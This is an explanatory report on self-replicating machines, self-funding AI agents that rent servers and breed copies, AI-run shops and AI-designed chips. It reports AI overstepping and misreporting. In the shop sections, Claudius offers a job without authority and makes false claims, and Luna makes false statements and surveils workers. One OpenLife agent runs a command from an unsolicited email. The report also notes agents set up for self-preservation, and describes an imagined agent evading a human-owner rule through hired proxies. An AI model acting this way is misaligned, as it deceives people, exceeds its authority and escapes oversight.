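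The figure depends heavily on how complexity is measured. Chirikjian lists several measures, including the number of solid pieces in a part, the energy needed to make it and the length of the program that controls its manufacture. The formula also does not account for who designed the parts. A server that sent its own chip layout to a factory would get the same score as one that bought a standard chip, although only the first would pass its hardware design on to its offspring.

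Chirikjian treats the disorder of the parts as a separate difficulty and measures it by entropy. If a part is equally likely to lie in any of *k* distinguishable positions, its entropy is log₂ *k* bits. A cube with six different faces can sit in a box in 24 ways, so its entropy is about 4.6 bits for a robot that has to place it correctly. Four such cubes have about 18 bits. If all the faces are alike and the cube works in any orientation, the entropy is zero, which is why symmetrical parts make replication easier. An online shop also removes most of the disorder, since its parts come with labels, part numbers and an address.

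### Closure and its arithmetic

*Closure* is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a system can supply for itself. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), another part of the NASA study, divides it into matter, energy and information: whether the system can handle matter in every way that building itself requires, generate enough energy in the right form, and control the whole process. The fixed server fails on matter and energy because it buys both, but it might do well on information.

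To check parts closure, imagine taking a factory to pieces and asking whether it can make every piece. Some pieces will call for an extra machine, which has pieces of its own, and these may call for further machines. Suppose that each kind of part adds an average of *m* new kinds to the list. A factory that starts with *n* kinds of part ends up with

*n* + *nm* + *nm*² + … = *n*/(1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is less than 1. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. Starting from 1,000 kinds of part, the factory needs 2,000 in all when *m* is 0.5, and 10,000 when *m* is 0.9. Even a complete list is not enough, because the factory also has to make enough of each part and make them fast enough.

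Full closure is possible on a large scale. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's observation that the factories of the United States, taken together, can produce more factories. The NASA team didn't know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

Under partial closure, the supply of imported parts eventually limits growth. Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes, makes 90% of its own mass and can build a copy in a year. Each copy then needs 10 tonnes of imports, which engineers call "vitamin parts". If 50 tonnes of imports arrive each year, the number of factories doubles for three years, from one to eight. In the fourth year, eight copies would need 80 tonnes of imports, but the 50 tonnes that arrive are enough for only five. From then on the total rises by five a year and reaches 43 after ten years. With unlimited imports it would have reached 1,024.

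A factory of mass *M* and closure *C* imports (1 − *C*)*M* for each copy. If suppliers deliver *S* tonnes a year, the factories can make at most *S*/((1 − *C*)*M*) copies a year, however many of them there are. Raising closure from 90% to 99% increases the limit in the example from 5 copies a year to 50, but doesn't remove it.

The last few percent of closure are usually the hardest to reach. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* calculates how much soil a factory on the Moon would need, assuming that it can recover 93% of each element in the soil. Lunar soil is about 13% iron, so a machine that is half iron requires about 4 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. The soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so a machine that is 1% copper requires about 750 kilograms. The study found that 90% closure would take between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product.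 Full closure would take 45 kilograms for a factory made of 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements in the study's estimate for American industry. It might therefore be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest.

Percentages by mass can also hide the most serious dependence. A gram of microchip counts the same as a gram of steel, but producing a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, as Friedman pointed out in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. For this reason, chips top nearly everybody's list of vitamin parts.

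Low closure need not slow the fixed server in the same way. Building more lunar factories doesn't pay for more rockets, but each new server earns income that can pay for its own parts. The population could therefore double repeatedly with almost no closure of matter or energy, as long as the servers stay profitable. Supply would limit growth once their orders became large enough to empty warehouses or raise prices.

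### What real machines receive

The NASA team proposed a demonstration close to von Neumann's reservoir. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, Robot 1 would take about two dozen subassemblies from marked bins and build Robot 2. It would then copy its software onto a diskette, insert the diskette into Robot 2 and press the start button. This would take less than an hour, and Robot 2 would then have to build Robot 3 to prove that it could reproduce too. The team estimated that the project would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars. About 22 years later, small robots at Johns Hopkins University, made from four complex parts based on LEGO, carried out a significant part of this plan.

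Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, went a little further with a robot that assembled an exact working replica of itself from six subsystems. The parts lay in a partly structured environment, so the robot didn't have to pick them out of a heap.

Sprovieri (2008), in *Sci-Fi on the Way to Reality?*, reports that a robot at Cornell University copied itself in 2.5 minutes, using motors, magnets and microcontrollers it had not made. The robot consisted of four motorised cubes, each 10 centimetres across, with electromagnets for holding on to other cubes and a microcontroller that ran a schedule of movements. It picked up more cubes at two feeding points and stacked them into a second robot, drawing its power through the baseplate. If each cube counts as one unit of complexity, the robot's degree of self-replication is 4, well below Chirikjian's guess of tens or hundreds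 for robots in general.

More recent modular robots can vary what they build. According to Robotics 24/7's *Robots Assemble*, MIT researchers published a system in November 2022 in which robots assemble walls, bridges and larger versions of themselves from five kinds of component, including powered joints, grippers and a control unit. The new robots can now differ in size from their builders, but the parts that are hardest to make still come ready-made.

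Other projects have tried to make the parts. RepRap is a 3D printer that prints plastic parts for more RepRaps. The Foresight Institute calls it about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because it makes about half of its own parts and making parts is about half of the problem. The other half is assembly, which a person does. In *Towards cyclic fabrication systems*, Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) set out to build a network of tools and processes that could produce most of its own components. They made an electric motor largely from raw materials, and a manipulator that could handle the kind of modules it was built from.

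The Autofac, an engineer's proposal named after a science fiction story, would combine both kinds of work. It would be a metal shed about a metre across, weighing about 50 kilograms, with robot arms and miniature machine tools inside. AI software in a distant data centre would run it and alert a person when it needed help. The shed would receive 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and produce a second shed about five weeks later.

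The five weeks come from a rough calculation. A machinist would need about a year to build the contents of another machine shop. Tools at a fifth of the normal size finish the job in a fifth of the time. Working day and night cuts that to a quarter, and clumsy robot arms double it. The result is 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year, which is about five weeks.

About 98% of an Autofac's inputs by weight are steel, lubricant and cutting fluid, but the other 2% includes all the electronics. Critics pointed out that an Autofac couldn't make its own chips, circuit boards, camera sensors or motor controllers. The engineer had never expected it to, and planned to import them in a "starter pack" of about a kilogram for each copy. The proposal describes eventually building a billion Autofacs, which would need about a million tonnes of starter packs.

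Critics also doubted that the shed could run without machinists. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its production. Its equipment could often run unattended for six hours or more, but some machines still needed frequent attention. Cutting tools also wear out. The engineer would use hardened steel bits that the shed could resharpen, but another critic noted that high-speed steel contains uncommon metals.

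Perhaps the most damaging criticism was that closure raises costs. Specialists use plastic cases and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper overall than the steel alternatives. A machine that makes everything from steel to achieve closure loses these savings. That may be sensible on the Moon, but a computer on Earth that buys its parts benefits from the specialists' work, so low closure could make it a more successful replicator.

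| System | What it receives | What it does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell's robot | Finished motorised cubes at known places, power | Picks up and joins the cubes |
| NASA's demonstration (proposed) | About two dozen subassemblies in marked bins, power | Assembles them and copies its software |
| RepRap | The parts it can't print, power, a person to assemble it | Prints about half of its parts |
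| Autofac (proposed) | Steel, lubricant, electronics, power, remote software | Machines and assembles its parts |
| NASA's lunar factory (proposed) | Soil, sunlight, probably some vitamin parts | Mines, refines, manufactures and assembles |
| Fixed server | A finished computer, power, labour | Decides, pays and copies its program |

The lunar factory remains a proposal. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described one that would start from a 100-ton seed and grow outwards in a circle. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) suggests landing only 10 tonnes, which would grow to 100 tonnes before it began to replicate. By Freitas and Zachary's definitions, growth adds mass to a machine, whereas replication produces a complete second one. A server that attaches another computer to its network has grown by these definitions, but it has replicated only if the new computer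 could carry on without it.

### Dependence and autonomy

A machine can make every part of itself and still have no autonomy. Freitas and Merkle describe replicators that contain no description of themselves and follow instructions broadcast from outside, one step at a time. A swarm of these could in principle mine and refine all its own material, but it would stop as soon as the broadcasts did. The fixed server is more like the transmitter that sends the instructions. It makes no parts, but it could decide what to build, when to build it and whom to pay.

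A machine can depend on suppliers without being controlled by them. Freitas and Merkle point out that humans must get vitamin C from their food, while most other vertebrates can make their own. Nobody considers humans less autonomous than rats because rats make their own vitamin C.

A supplier has power over a self-replicating machine only if it can refuse to supply a part and the machine can't easily get that part elsewhere. Chirikjian recommends building replicators that need some parts they can't make, partly because a shortage of those parts would stop them from multiplying out of control. This works well on the Moon, where one space agency might control every delivery. It works less well for a part that thousands of shops sell to anyone with a bank card. If only one manufacturer makes the part, it could stop the machines from replicating, but only if it knew which orders came from them.

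Even with many suppliers, the server could run only for a while, and couldn't repair anything, if the power stations, couriers and chip factories all stopped. For now, depending on suppliers also means depending on people, but the number of people could fall without any change to the server. Freitas and Zachary report that the Japanese company Fanuc planned a factory in 1980 where robots would make other robots, and where the workforce would eventually be less than a tenth of the usual size. If warehouses, delivery firms and chip factories were automated in the same way, the server would depend on far fewer people, but it would still buy everything it used, and its closure would still be close to zero.

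## Can a program earn money and buy what it needs?

In a talk at Edinburgh's Turing Festival on 23 August 2013, the software developer Mike Hearn described how machines could hold money and make business decisions, using the example of a driverless taxi that owns itself. Duivestein (2014), in *THE FUTURE OF MONEY*, wondered what would then become of banks and insurance companies.

As Hearn explained in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, the taxi would bid for passengers in an online market and spend its fares on fuel, insurance and repairs. It would also hire human programmers to improve its code. After an update, it would use the new software for half of its trips and the old software for the rest, then decide whether to keep the change. Cars with spare money would pool it to pay a factory to build another car. This "child" would owe its parents a share of its profits until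 it had paid off its "birth loan". If there was too little work, a car could move to another city or switch itself off for a while. A car that ran out of money would end up as scrap.

The taxi covers more of the loop than the 2008 proposal for a building full of computers, because it checks whether each change is an improvement. It can do this by comparing takings, without analyzing the code. But it buys its designs from programmers and car makers, so people still do the design work. Hearn presented the idea as a thought experiment and wasn't trying to build it.

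David Bailey, a car-industry expert at Aston Business School, told the BBC that large fleets would out-compete self-owning cars because they could buy and build more cheaply. Hearn also suspected that companies such as Google and Uber would dominate the market. Any machine that buys its own parts one at a time, at retail prices, has the same disadvantage.

Hearn wanted the cars to use Bitcoin, a digital currency whose "wallets" can be used by anyone or anything that holds the right secret key. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024) built a small version of the idea, described in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*. Their programs live on Ethereum, a shared ledger that can also run code. Each program sells pictures of itself and, when it has saved enough, makes a slightly mutated copy. By 2022 there were 225 of them on a test network, where the currency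 has no real value. A program on Ethereum can't start anything by itself, so these programs pay outsiders slightly more than it costs to trigger them.

### A server that rents its own offspring

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, which does something similar with rented servers. Each server has its own Bitcoin wallet and shares freely licensed videos over BitTorrent, a system for passing files between users. It rents from SporeStack, a company that sells server time for Bitcoin and lets programs place the orders. A person sets up the first server, and servers then rent, pay for and install others.

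Every twelve hours, each server works through a short list:

1. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends all its Bitcoin to the richest server it can find and lets its lease expire.
2. If its lease has less than 30 days to run, it buys enough credit to bring it back to 30.
3. If it can afford a child, it creates one.
4. Otherwise, it waits for another twelve hours.

A server measures its wealth in days of rent, counting both prepaid time and Bitcoin. It can have a child only if it would still have at least

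60 × (1 + *caution*) days

left afterwards. Caution is a number between 0.35 and 0.9, so the required reserve is between 81 and 114 days. The first server has a caution of 0.5 and must keep 90 days.

Suppose that a server with a caution of 0.5 has 180 days of rent, worth €588 at €98 for 30 days. The child's first 30 days cost €98, which leaves 150 days. The parent has already paid for 30 of these on its own lease and can't give them away, so it has 120 days' worth of Bitcoin to share. The child inherits 40% of this, or 48 days (€157). The parent keeps 102 days (€333), which is above its minimum of 90, so it goes ahead. The child starts with 78 days.

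For a parent with *R* days, the amount left is

*R* − 30 − 0.4(*R* − 60) = 0.6*R* − 6.

A server with a caution of 0.5 therefore needs 160 days before it can reproduce. The least cautious server needs 145, and the most cautious needs 200. In the example, neither the parent nor the child can afford another child until it earns more money.

Caution is also the only setting that changes between generations. The child receives its parent's value, moved a fifth of the way back towards 0.5, plus a small random change. A parent with a caution of 0.6 will have children whose caution averages 0.58.

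Nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment, so buying a server twice by mistake would be expensive. Each server therefore records what it is about to buy before it pays. If it crashes during a purchase, it checks its wallet's history for the payment before trying again.

### Thirty-three servers and no customers

Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the program on a single workstation, running the real code with a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of SporeStack's service. Each "server" was a container, a sealed-off part of the workstation that behaves like a separate computer. A simulated day took about 22 seconds.

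In one run, the first server received €10,000 and no server earned anything. The program used the money to create 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. The run shows that the program follows its rules, but also that replication achieves little without income. At €3.27 a day, €10,000 pays for 3,061 days of rent however many servers share it, so a single server could have run for more than eight years.

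The other run added simulated income of up to ten times the rent. The designers set it that high because the private network lost about half of the payments, but the average server still received several times its rent. The workstation could handle only about 60 to 80 servers, so the payments stopped when there were 60 and resumed when the number fell to 40. In 510 simulated days there were 268 births and 190 deaths. The run ended when the workstation crashed.

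Less cautious servers had about 50% more children while money was coming in, and they also died slightly less often when it stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected caution to help servers survive the periods without income. They concluded that selection favoured low caution, probably because these periods were too short to make risky behaviour a disadvantage.

The make-up of the population is harder to interpret. On day 450, 43% of servers had a caution above 0.504 and 40% had one below 0.432, while the middle group had shrunk from 43% to 16%. So the less cautious servers reproduced faster but hadn't taken over. A single run with such generous income can't show what would happen if customers stayed away for months.

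People also wrote every improvement to the code. In normal use, each server checks a public code repository once a minute and installs any update it finds without verifying who wrote it, so anyone who took over the repository would control every server. The designers plan to let users vote on updates instead. They switched updating off for the simulation, where the imitation market never changed its prices or its software. A real supplier might change either, and somebody would then have to rewrite the program. EternalSeedBox can replicate, but it has no way to improve itself apart from that one inherited number.

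The system also has no customers yet. A server needs to earn €3.27 a day to cover its rent, but the designers have left the method of payment for later. They calculate that storage costs €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times what large commercial services charge. They hope people will pay extra for material that other services refuse to carry, but the current catalogue comes from YouTube, where anyone can watch the videos for free.

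### Breaking even

A program reaches *break-even* when its income covers the cost of running it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for an agent as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right side is the total cost of querying the language model, paid tools, server rental and storage, payment fees, and repeating work that went wrong.

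An agent that covers its costs on average can still fail to survive. Suppose an agent costs $10 a day to run and receives a single payment of $350 at the end of each month. It makes a profit, but if it starts with $200, it will run out of money on day 20.

Qu and colleagues argue that earning money is the weak step, partly because small mistakes build up over long jobs. They say most of the other pieces already exist, since agents can hold cryptocurrency, rent servers and copy their code onto them. There is also little evidence about profit, because tests of agents rarely measure both revenue and costs. The paper cites a developer's report of an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a language model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run in some configurations. At that price, running the blogging agent non-stop for the week would have cost $168 and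 left about $32, but its actual costs are unknown.

Their main evidence is the *Remote Labor Index*, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design. Human judges compare each AI system's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test, every agent scored below 3%. Qu and colleagues quote a score of 2.5%.

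That figure soon went out of date. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder puts the combined value of the projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. If an agent attempted all of them and clients paid only for acceptable work, a 2.5% success rate would earn $15 per attempt and a 16.1% rate would earn about $97. These estimates are probably too high, because the easier projects are likely to pay less. Even so, $97 could buy a lot of computing.

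A freelancer whose work was unacceptable five times out of six would soon lose its clients, however cheaply it worked. An agent that could recognise its own bad work would do much better, because it could hand in only the good projects and refund the rest. Any agent would also have to find clients, whereas the test supplies each project and its instructions. For similar reasons, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) cautions that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

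### Agents that had to pay their way

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving agents real money and letting them look for their own work. The six agents ran on several language models and could use the internet, write programs and post on social media. Each use of a model reduced the agent's budget, and an agent with no money left would stop. The researchers removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation and described the agents in their prompts as artificial life.

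The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May 2026, the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. After 85 days, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, a third of a day's basic income. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

Some of the waste was easy to fix. At first, the system woke an agent every five minutes, even at night, and spent most of the daily budget on wake-ups after which the agent just went back to sleep. Earning money was harder because websites asked for phone numbers or tests to prove that the user was human, so people had to create accounts for the agents. One agent took a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email.

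Masumori and colleagues also noticed that a model good at solving problems it is given is much worse at finding problems worth solving. This weakness might matter more for a self-funding program than its score on freelance projects. However, the researchers kept changing the system while it ran, and they weren't trying to maximise income. A team trying to build a profitable agent would probably have earned more than $5.

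Some agents have instead raised money by creating and selling digital tokens. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents pay for their computing this way and also breed new agents. Qu and colleagues point out that most agents of this kind depend on "meme coins", cryptocurrencies that people mostly buy as a joke or a gamble. The income is real, but it depends on speculators staying interested and on platforms continuing to allow it.

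The most ambitious claims come from Conway Research's *Automaton*, free software that its makers call the first AI able to earn its own existence "without needing a human". Each automaton creates a cryptocurrency wallet, then repeatedly chooses an action, takes it and checks the result. It can edit its own code, except for some protected files. If it does well, it can rent space for a child, put money in the child's wallet and write its first instructions. It also passes on fixed rules, the first of which forbids harming people even if the automaton would otherwise run out of money.

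An automaton adjusts its spending to its balance. When money is short, it switches to a cheaper language model and drops non-essential tasks. When the balance is close to zero, it does little except look for income, and at zero it stops. But a cheaper model is probably also worse at earning, so an automaton that runs low on money may find it hard to recover.

All of this describes what the software is meant to do. Conway Research gives no income figures, so we can't tell whether any automaton has broken even. People are also more involved than the slogan suggests. Somebody installs each automaton, writes its first instructions, and can add money to it with a built-in command. The automatons rent their computers from Conway's own cloud service, and the project's creator buys the servers for that service.

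### An AI shopkeeper

Trading in physical goods also means handling deliveries, stock and customers who try to get a bargain. In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The model, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system.

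Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two companies that sold Dutch products. It also ordered tungsten cubes, which became popular after someone requested one as a joke. But its email tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, acted as the wholesaler, and its employees stocked the fridge.

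The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to almost anybody who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

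Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, in which the company used newer models and improved the scaffold. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and compare prices in a web browser. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer, which was one of the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

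Adding an AI manager helped less. The manager cut the number of discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

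Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself. Anthropic gave it no payment system so that a person would check every purchase. People also stocked the shelves and stopped it from making bad deals. In one case, an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions months in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

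The shop's profits are therefore weak evidence that an agent could support itself. Anthropic gives no figures for the cost of the models or the staff's time, both of which the shop would have to cover to break even. However, the shop's customers tried unusually hard to trick it. A computer that orders memory from a shop with fixed prices has much less opportunity to give money away.

Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna placed some large unnecessary orders and made mistakes in staff schedules. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. But on 22 April 2026, one of the founders said in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena,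 2026) that the shop was already profitable. He gave no accounts, so he may have meant only that sales had exceeded day-to-day costs, not that the shop had recovered any of the $100,000.

### Hiring people

A program that can't do physical work needs to hire people who can. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius, without permission, offered that employee a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

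Luna did have that authority. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. At a café that Andon Labs runs in the same way, an agent found a barista by reading CVs and interviewing applicants by phone. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident report with an AI-written summary, states that Luna made false statements about the shop, monitored its workers and mistakenly tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan.

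Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna chose them, but their wages don't depend on its funds, so the job is much easier to accept than one from a program that might run out of money.

The fixed server would need a technician for only an hour or two. Qu and colleagues mention a website, RentaHuman, where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. A worker who is paid in advance for a short job also avoids most of the risk.

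### Who signs the contract?

Andon Market's website calls the business "AI-owned" and lists Luna as "Owner", but in law this is just advertising. Qu and colleagues explain that legal systems don't currently recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. A program can own a shop, sign a lease or open a bank account only on behalf of a person or company. If the program causes harm, the claim is normally against its developer or operator.

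Cryptocurrency gets around part of this problem because spending it requires only the wallet's key, not the proof of identity that a bank asks for. Some companies that sell server time or access to language models accept cryptocurrency, so a program can buy both without a bank account. EternalSeedBox rents from SporeStack for this reason.

A program that can pay for things still has no legal rights. If a supplier takes its money and sends nothing, the program can't sue. It could limit the risk by paying for server time one month at a time, but a computer costs far more, and the whole price may be due before delivery. A supplier can't take a program to court over an unpaid bill either, so it would probably refuse to give the program credit. Hearn's birth loan would need a human or corporate guarantor, at least until the law changed.

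Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited form of legal personality, similar to that of a company. Courts could then fine an agent, freeze its money or require it to have insurance. They warn that developers might use this to escape responsibility, so they suggest that people who help launch an agent or profit from it should remain liable.

The simplest arrangement today is for a person or company to own everything and let the program make the decisions. The program could then run the whole loop, but the owner could close its accounts at any time. If the owner died, a program with a bank account would probably lose access to its money when the bank found out. A program with its own cryptocurrency wallet could carry on, as Hu and Fangting point out, but no one would be responsible for what it did.

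In one imagined scenario, a 2035 rule requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. An agent gets around the rule by hiring people to pass the identity checks for an owner who doesn't exist, which then allows it to inherit itself.

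## Can AI design new computer hardware and have it made?

A program with money and a willing owner could buy a new computer, but to improve its hardware on its own, it would have to design something new and find someone to make it. AI agents can now do most of the design work for a small processor in hours or days. Manufacturing still takes months, and the most advanced factories serve only very wealthy customers.

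### From specification to working machine

A new chip goes through seven stages before a computer can use it.

1. **Specification.** Somebody decides what the chip must do, how fast, and with how much power.
2. **Logic description.** Designers write code, usually in a language such as Verilog, that states what each part of the chip stores and computes at every tick of its clock. Engineers call this code RTL, short for register-transfer level.
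3. **Verification.** They simulate the design and compare its behaviour with what the specification requires.
4. **Physical layout.** Software turns the code into circuits, arranges them on the chip and draws the wires between them. The result is a file that gives the shape of every layer. Sending this file to the factory is called *tape-out*.
5. **Fabrication.** The factory makes a set of masks, which work like stencils for light, and uses them to print the layers one by one onto a silicon wafer.
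6. **Packaging and testing.** Another factory, or another part of the same one, cuts up the wafer, connects each chip to a package and tests it.
7. **Installation.** The chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a computer, and the computer into a building with power and cooling.

| Stage | What AI does now | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Compares options, sometimes proposes an architecture | Choose the purpose and the targets |
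| Logic description | Writes all the code for small processors | Review and approve the code in most commercial projects |
| Verification | Writes tests, finds and fixes faults | Decide what counts as correct and when to stop testing |
| Physical layout | Arranges blocks and operates the layout software | Set the limits and approve the tape-out |
| Fabrication | Helps to find defects | Run and repair the factory |
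| Packaging and testing | Helps to find defects | Run the equipment and deal with failures |
| Installation | Can order the work | Do nearly all of it |

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from the start-up Verkor, estimates that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending, and *AgentDV* (2026) puts it at 50–60% of project time. A software company can correct a mistake after release, but a chip company may need new masks, and a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

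The work of designing chips has also been growing. SemiAnalysis reports that chips become about 50% more complex each year, while designers become only about 20% more productive. If both rates continued, each year's chips would take 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 times as much work as those of the year before, doubling the work roughly every three years. Chip companies therefore had a strong reason to automate design long before language models could write Verilog.

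### A processor in twelve hours

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, took a 219-word specification and within 12 hours produced several versions of a small processor, VerCore, each with a finished layout. The specification asked for a processor that uses RISC-V, a free standard set of instructions, and handles each instruction in five steps. It also set a target speed of 1.6 GHz and a maximum average of 1.5 clock ticks per instruction.

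The best version reached 1.48 GHz, about 7% short of the target. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard speed test. Krishna and colleagues compare this to the Intel Celeron SU2300, a budget laptop processor from 2011.

To check its work, the agent ran the same programs on its design and on Spike, a trusted software model of a RISC-V processor, and compared the results instruction by instruction. One early version got its third result wrong because the program had jumped to a new place in the code, but the processor failed to discard the next instruction, which it had already fetched from the old place. The agent searched a recording of the processor's internal signals, found the leftover instruction, and worked out which part of the logic should have removed it.

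The agent was less reliable at judging how fast a circuit would run. Verilog describes circuits whose parts all operate at once, while most programming languages describe steps that happen in order. The underlying models sometimes confused the two, and once assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. The layout software's timing reports revealed the mistake, but the agent had already wasted work on it.

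When the developers left the limit on ticks per instruction out of the specification, the agent sometimes designed a chip that was much slower at jumps. Krishna and colleagues therefore expect experienced human architects to remain essential. This would be a problem for the fixed server, which has to write the specification itself and has no architect to notice what is missing.

Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that VerCore exists only in simulation. Its layout follows the rules of ASAP7, an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. No factory uses exactly those rules, so somebody would have to redo the layout before making the chip. The layout is only 70 micrometres across, about the width of a human hair, because VerCore is a bare core without the memory and connections that a complete processor needs.

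The result doesn't seem to depend on Verkor's software. Hsu, working alone on one workstation with an agent on an ordinary consumer subscription, took a similar five-step processor to 1.55 GHz under the same academic rules (*From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*). Verkor has moved on to a chip for running AI models. Its agent built that chip in 80 hours, according to the title of a follow-up paper that *CHIA* (2026) cites.

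### Faster than Nvidia, on paper

The start-up Architect Labs has designed *Redwood*, an *accelerator*, which is a chip specialised for running AI models. It is intended for robots and drones with little power to spare. Two human architects wrote the specification. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's AI system then generated the logic, tests, formal proofs and supporting software in under two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification. After a change to the specification, the system could produce and check a new version in less than 48 hours.

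Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. This is much stronger evidence that the design works than a simulation would be, because the design has to run in real time with real memory. Architect Labs says the first version it loaded onto the FPGA had no bugs. The company also reports that, for every block of the design, its tests exercised at least 95% of the code and at least 95% of the situations on a checklist. Such tests can still miss a fault that appears only when two unusual situations coincide.

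The FPGA version is slower than the chip it is supposed to beat. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, reports that the FPGA version produced 12.1 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. Architect Labs projects that Redwood would reach 49, or 1.75 times Nvidia's speed, if Samsung made it with an 8-nanometre process. The company also expects it to use 1.9 times less power, which would give it about 3.4 times the performance per watt.

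The projection therefore assumes that the manufactured chip would run about four times as fast as the FPGA. This is plausible, since a fixed circuit is usually much faster than a rearrangeable one, and the company based its estimate on measurements from the FPGA. But nobody has measured the speed or power of a manufactured Redwood. It may also face faster competition, since R&D World reports that Nvidia plans to release a successor to the current, improved Jetson in the first half of 2027, with twice its AI performance.

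*Redwood* also reports that Qwen, an openly available language model, ran on Redwood and helped to design the next version. The paper calls this "an early step toward recursive self-improvement". That seems fair if the emphasis is on "early", because people still wrote the specification and this was only the first round.

### Four and a half times better than what?

In November 2026 Architect Labs presented Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set. The team chose which programs the processor should run well and how to score it. AI agents then read research papers, compared possible architectures and developed the one they chose as far as a 7-nanometre layout.

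Frostbite's compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chip, turns each program into a network of nodes. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* explains that each step of the computation affects only two connected nodes. Pairs that are ready to run never overlap, so the chip can process them all at once without first working out which instructions depend on one another, as most processors must. The design has 16 identical tiles, each with its own memory, and an idle tile can take waiting work from a neighbour.

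The agents first wrote a 141-page design document, but the team deleted it after the first version of the logic because many of its numbers were physically unrealistic. According to IT之家's *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍*, the agents replaced it with a model of the whole chip that ran about 200 times as fast as a detailed simulation. The model's early power estimates were wrong by as much as 250%, but repeated comparison with the actual circuit design brought the error below 5%. The agents then tried 58 changes and kept 37.

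Four Frostbite tiles achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing processor core of similar size, averaged over 25 programs. The agents had used ten of these to tune the design, and on those the figure was 6.02. On the 15 that the team held back until the end, it was 3.83. The overall figure is a geometric mean, which combines them as follows:

6.02^(10/25) × 3.83^(15/25) ≈ 4.59.

The lower figure is a better guide to how Frostbite would handle new programs. It is an average of results ranging from 1.15 times for a recursive calculation of Fibonacci numbers to 23.12 times for a kind of image processing that divides easily into separate jobs.

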